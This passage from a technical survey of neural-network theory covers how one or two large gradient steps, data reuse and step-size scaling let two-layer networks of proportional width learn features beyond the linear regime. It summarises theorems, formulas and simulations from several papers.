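| t | 0 | 1 |
| t² | 1/4 | 5.6 |
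| t³ | 1/3 | 10 |
| t⁴ | 3/8 | 13 |
| t⁵ | 2/5 | 16 |
| all degrees | 1/2 | 32 |

A feature appears only if the activation has the matching Hermite coefficient. A tanh network skips the even powers, and ReLU skips t³.

Moniri and colleagues prove that the feature matrix equals the initial one plus these terms, up to a remainder of smaller norm, and that the limiting training and test errors depend only on this approximation. These limiting errors change only when α crosses a threshold. When α is below 1/4, training improves only the model's linear part. When α is between 1/4 and 1/3, the model also learns some of the target's quadratic part, even though n is only proportional to d.

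The additional gain is proportional to ‖β‖⁴ times the squared quadratic coefficient of the target, so it vanishes for a target with no linear part. The network learns quadratic functions of ⟨β̂,x⟩, which help only if β̂ points in the right direction.

In a simulation with n = 1000, N = 500 and d = 300, Moniri and colleagues compared two targets with the same linear part. One had Gaussian label noise of variance one, and the other had a quadratic part of the same variance. The error curves nearly coincided up to α = 1/4 and then separated, as the theory predicts. The staircase is hard to see at this size, because the thresholds for t² and t³ differ by less than a factor of two in η.

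### The largest step

At α = 1/2, each neuron moves a distance comparable to its original length, and the number of added terms becomes infinite. For this case Ba and colleagues prove an upper bound on the test error instead of an exact formula. Suppose the target is g(⟨u,x⟩) for a unit vector u. Neurons with similar output weights shift by similar amounts, and averaging them over their initial directions produces a smoothed activation. The bound depends on how well this smoothed activation can match g:

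τ_* = min over κ of E[(g(G) − E_{G′}[σ(κG + G′)])²],

where G and G′ are independent standard Gaussians and E_{G′} averages over G′ alone. The initial output weights are Gaussian, so some neurons receive roughly the best κ whatever it is. For a bounded activation, a suitable ridge penalty and enough samples per dimension, the test error is at most

10τ_* + C(√(τ_* d/n) + d/n)

for some constant C.

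If σ and g are both erf, averaging over G′ turns erf(κG + G′) into erf(κG/√3). Choosing κ = √3 makes τ_* zero, so the error is at most of order d/n. When n is proportional to d, a fixed kernel's error can't go below 0.040, the variance of erf's nonlinear part. Ba and colleagues also prove that a tanh network beats the linear limit on a tanh target. For many other pairs of σ and g, τ_* is too large for the bound to show any advantage.

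Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, derived an error formula for this step size with the non-rigorous replica method. They assume an odd activation and equal initial output weights, and model the trained weights as a random matrix plus one spike. The features then behave like

m_0(κ) 1 + m_1(κ) Wx + m_2(κ) z,

where κ is now the input's projection on the spike direction, W is the random part of the weights and z is independent Gaussian noise. This is the Gaussian equivalent model with coefficients that depend on κ. The network can therefore learn nonlinear functions of κ but only linear functions of the remaining directions. In a simulation with a tanh network and a tanh target in 2000 dimensions, the fitted function along the target direction was a straight line without the gradient step. It closely followed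 tanh when the step used 2.5d samples.

In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024) prove these predictions when the gradient step uses at least d^(1+c) samples for some c > 0. When the number of samples is only proportional to d, they find that the random part of the trained weights is larger in some directions than in others. The model of Cui and colleagues leaves this out, so it is only an approximation in that case, although it matched simulations closely.

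The theorem of Dandi and colleagues also allows the initial output weights to take several values, which affects the functions the network can learn. With erf activation and a single value, all neurons shift by the same amount and the network can express only S-shaped functions of κ, whereas two values are enough for functions that rise and fall.

### Two steps and reused data

A single step lets the network learn only one direction, and that direction is useless if the target has no linear part. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) shows that a second step can overcome both limitations. The two step sizes are of order N^(α_1) and N^(α_2), with both exponents at least 0 and below 1/2. The loss decreases as the outputs correlate more strongly with the labels, and it has nearly the same effect on the first step as squared loss. The proofs assume polynomial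 activations and targets.

The second gradient multiplies each label by the neuron's slope, and the slope now depends on the shift from the first step. The average of σ′(G + s_i) is again a power series in s_i, whose k-th coefficient is proportional to μ_{k+1}. The second step therefore moves the neurons along several directions,

v_k = (1/n) Σ_t y_t ŷ_t^k x_t, for k = 0, 1, 2, …,

where ŷ_t = ⟨β̂,x_t⟩ is the prediction of the linear estimate from the first step. Neuron i moves along v_k by an amount proportional to η_2 η_1^k a_i^(k+1). Across all neurons, this gives a rank-one matrix with norm of order

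N^(α_2 − k(1/2 − α_1)).

The initial weight matrix has norm of order one, so the k-th term is negligible when the exponent is negative. The direction v_0 is another linear estimate like β̂. The number of further directions is

⌊α_2/(1/2 − α_1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down, unless the activation's degree sets a lower limit. If α_1 + α_2 is below 1/2, there are no further directions, and two steps on the same data amount to one step of size η_1 + η_2. As α_1 approaches 1/2, the number keeps growing for any fixed α_2 > 0.

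For example, if α_1 = 0.3 and α_2 = 0.4, the formula gives 0.4/0.2 = 2. For N = 20,000, the sizes, ignoring constants, are as follows.

| k | Order of the norm | Value at N = 20,000 | Present for tanh? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | N^0.4 | 53 | yes |
| 1 | N^0.2 | 7.2 | no, because μ_2 = 0 |
| 2 | N^0 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | N^(−0.2) | 0.14 | no, because μ_4 = 0 |

The k = 2 term is exactly at its threshold. Its norm stays of order one as N grows, so whether it separates from the bulk depends on the constants. Moniri and Hassani simulated this case with tanh, d = 14,000, n = 40,000 and the noiseless target z³ − 3z, where z = ⟨u,x⟩. The weight matrix had one outlying singular value after the first step and two after the second, which fits the terms k = 0 and k = 2.

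This target has no linear part, so β̂ contains no information about u. The second singular vector still aligned with u when both steps used the same 40,000 samples, but neither singular vector did when the second step used fresh samples.

The difference comes from the predictions ŷ_t. If sample t helped to compute β̂, then ŷ_t contains the term y_t‖x_t‖²/n, or about (d/n)y_t, so the prediction partly remembers the label. The product y_tŷ_t² in v_2 then contains (d/n)² y_t³. The cube of z³ − 3z does have a linear part, and the inner product ⟨u,v_2⟩ tends to

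(d/n)² E[G(G³ − 3G)³] = 324 (d/n)²,

or about 40 in the simulation. With fresh samples, ŷ_t contains no trace of y_t and the inner product tends to zero. Moniri and Hassani prove that with fresh data, no v_k aligns with a direction on which the target has no linear dependence.

Reusing data does not help with every such target. If the target is an even function of z, like z² − 1, then every power of the label is also even, and by the formula the inner product of u with every v_k still tends to zero. The theorems also describe only the weight matrix, not the test error after the output weights are refitted.

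### The best possible learner for a wide target

The targets so far depend on one direction or a few. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, consider a target that is itself a wide network,

y = Σ_i v_i σ(⟨w_i,x⟩) + noise of variance τ²,

whose width k grows in proportion to d. The v_i are now numbers whose squares sum to one. They calculate the lowest test error that any method could reach, even one that knows everything about the target except its first-layer weights.

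Earlier work found that this best learner does no better than linear regression when n is also proportional to d. For such targets, the linear limit therefore applies to every method, not only to fixed kernels. One large step succeeds at this sample size only when the target has very few directions.

Nguyen and Barbier study samples far more numerous than d, and activations with μ_2 = 0. The best learner recovers the weights of neuron i only if

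(n/d) v_i² / (τ² + e)

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation, where e is the test error. As n grows, the neurons pass this threshold in order of their output weights. Each one goes abruptly from unrecoverable to partly recovered, and the test error drops at the same moment. The learning curve is therefore a staircase in the number of samples. In the one-step theory of Moniri and colleagues, the stairs come from increasing the step size, and each adds a higher power of the same projection.

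If all neurons have equal weight, v_i² = 1/k and the threshold is n of order kd, which is order d². If v_i falls like 1/i, the strongest neurons become learnable with far fewer samples. The number of learnable neurons then grows like √(n/d), so quadrupling the samples doubles it. The error falls like 1/√n until all k neurons are learnable, at n of order k²d, and like 1/n after that.

These results come from a heuristic argument that isolates one neuron and treats the uncertainty about the rest as Gaussian noise. Simulations agreed with the predicted errors for d around 200. However, the simulated learner started from the true weights of the neurons predicted to be learnable, so the simulations don't confirm when neurons become learnable.

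Networks trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, came fairly close to the optimum. They followed the predicted scaling when their width was near the number of learnable neurons, but much wider networks overfitted. With many samples, the roughly 5 per cent of neurons with the smallest output weights remained unlearned.

### Training until convergence

Analysing a nonlinear network of proportional width is much harder over all of training than over one or two steps. Exact results exist for linear networks, which have no activation function. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) studies x ↦ AVᵀx, where V is the first layer and A the second. The input, hidden and output dimensions grow in proportion, the inputs are exactly uncorrelated in the training data, and training uses infinitesimal steps. A starts at zero, and V starts at small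 random values with squared scale ε.

Let C be the matrix of average products of outputs and inputs, which a perfect linear fit would reproduce. Near the start, the weights along a singular direction of C with singular value c grow like √ε e^(ct). The product AVᵀ grows like ε e^(2ct), so it reaches order one at time

t = log(1/ε)/(2c).

For ε = 10⁻⁸, the network learns a singular value of 2 at time 4.6, a value of 1 at time 9.2 and a value of 0.5 at time 18.4.

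The singular directions align with those of C much earlier, at times that don't grow as ε shrinks. Meanwhile, the loss stays at its initial value because the weights are still tiny. Earlier researchers named this silent alignment, and Martin and colleagues prove that it happens from a random start in the proportional limit. An unchanged loss therefore doesn't show that the first layer is unchanged. The result describes only the fit to the training data, and it doesn't show how nonlinear learning begins, because the network's output is linear in x throughout.

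For quadratic activations, *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) follows the whole training path when the network and its target both have width proportional to d. It replaces the centred matrices xxᵀ with symmetric Gaussian matrices that have the same covariance. Heuristic arguments and simulations support this replacement, but it has not been proved for the training path. The network's output is linear in xxᵀ, so this form of Gaussian equivalence keeps the quadratic information that the usual form treats as noise.

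### What takes a network out of the linear regime

As in lazy training, how far the neurons move depends on the scale of the output weights. To fit the labels, each neuron must move a distance of order one if the output weights are of order 1/√N, as in the one-step analyses, but only about 1/√N if they are of order one. Ba and colleagues trained ReLU networks with both scalings on 512-dimensional inputs, with ten times as many neurons and samples as dimensions. The target was made of two ReLU neurons. Both networks reached a training loss below 0.001, but the neurons turned towards the target's two directions with the smaller output weights and stayed near their starting points with the larger ones.

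Training for more steps can compensate for a small step size. The theorem on Gaussian equivalence covers a fixed number of small steps, and Ba and colleagues saw the equivalence fail in some longer runs. If small steps kept adding up as the first two do, about N^(1/4) steps of fixed size would reach the threshold for quadratic features, but no theorem covers that many steps.

Sample size limits how much a trained first layer can learn. When n is proportional to d, one gradient step finds at most one useful direction, according to Dandi et al., as cited by Moniri et al. If the target's lowest non-zero Hermite degree is k, finding the direction in one step takes on the order of d^k samples. Reusing data over two steps avoids this requirement for some targets, such as z³ − 3z.

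Step size matters even with the larger output weights that favour lazy training. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) trained both layers of a tanh network with n = 2000, N = 1500 and d = 1000. The target was mainly a softplus function, log(1 + e^z), of one projection of the input, scaled to unit variance.

| Training method | Learning rate | Test error | Spectrum after training |
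|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised network | none | 0.32 | unchanged |
| Gradient descent | 5 | 0.36 | unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.37 | unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | 0.24 | one spike |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.21 | heavy tail |

For gradient descent with small steps, Wang and colleagues prove that the bulk of the spectrum stays the same throughout training. With larger steps, a spike appeared and aligned with the target, and the test error fell well below that of the linearised network. These errors don't show that the network learned anything nonlinear, because the nonlinear part of softplus accounts for about 8 per cent of its variance. The best linear function would therefore have a test error of about 0.08, lower than any in the table.
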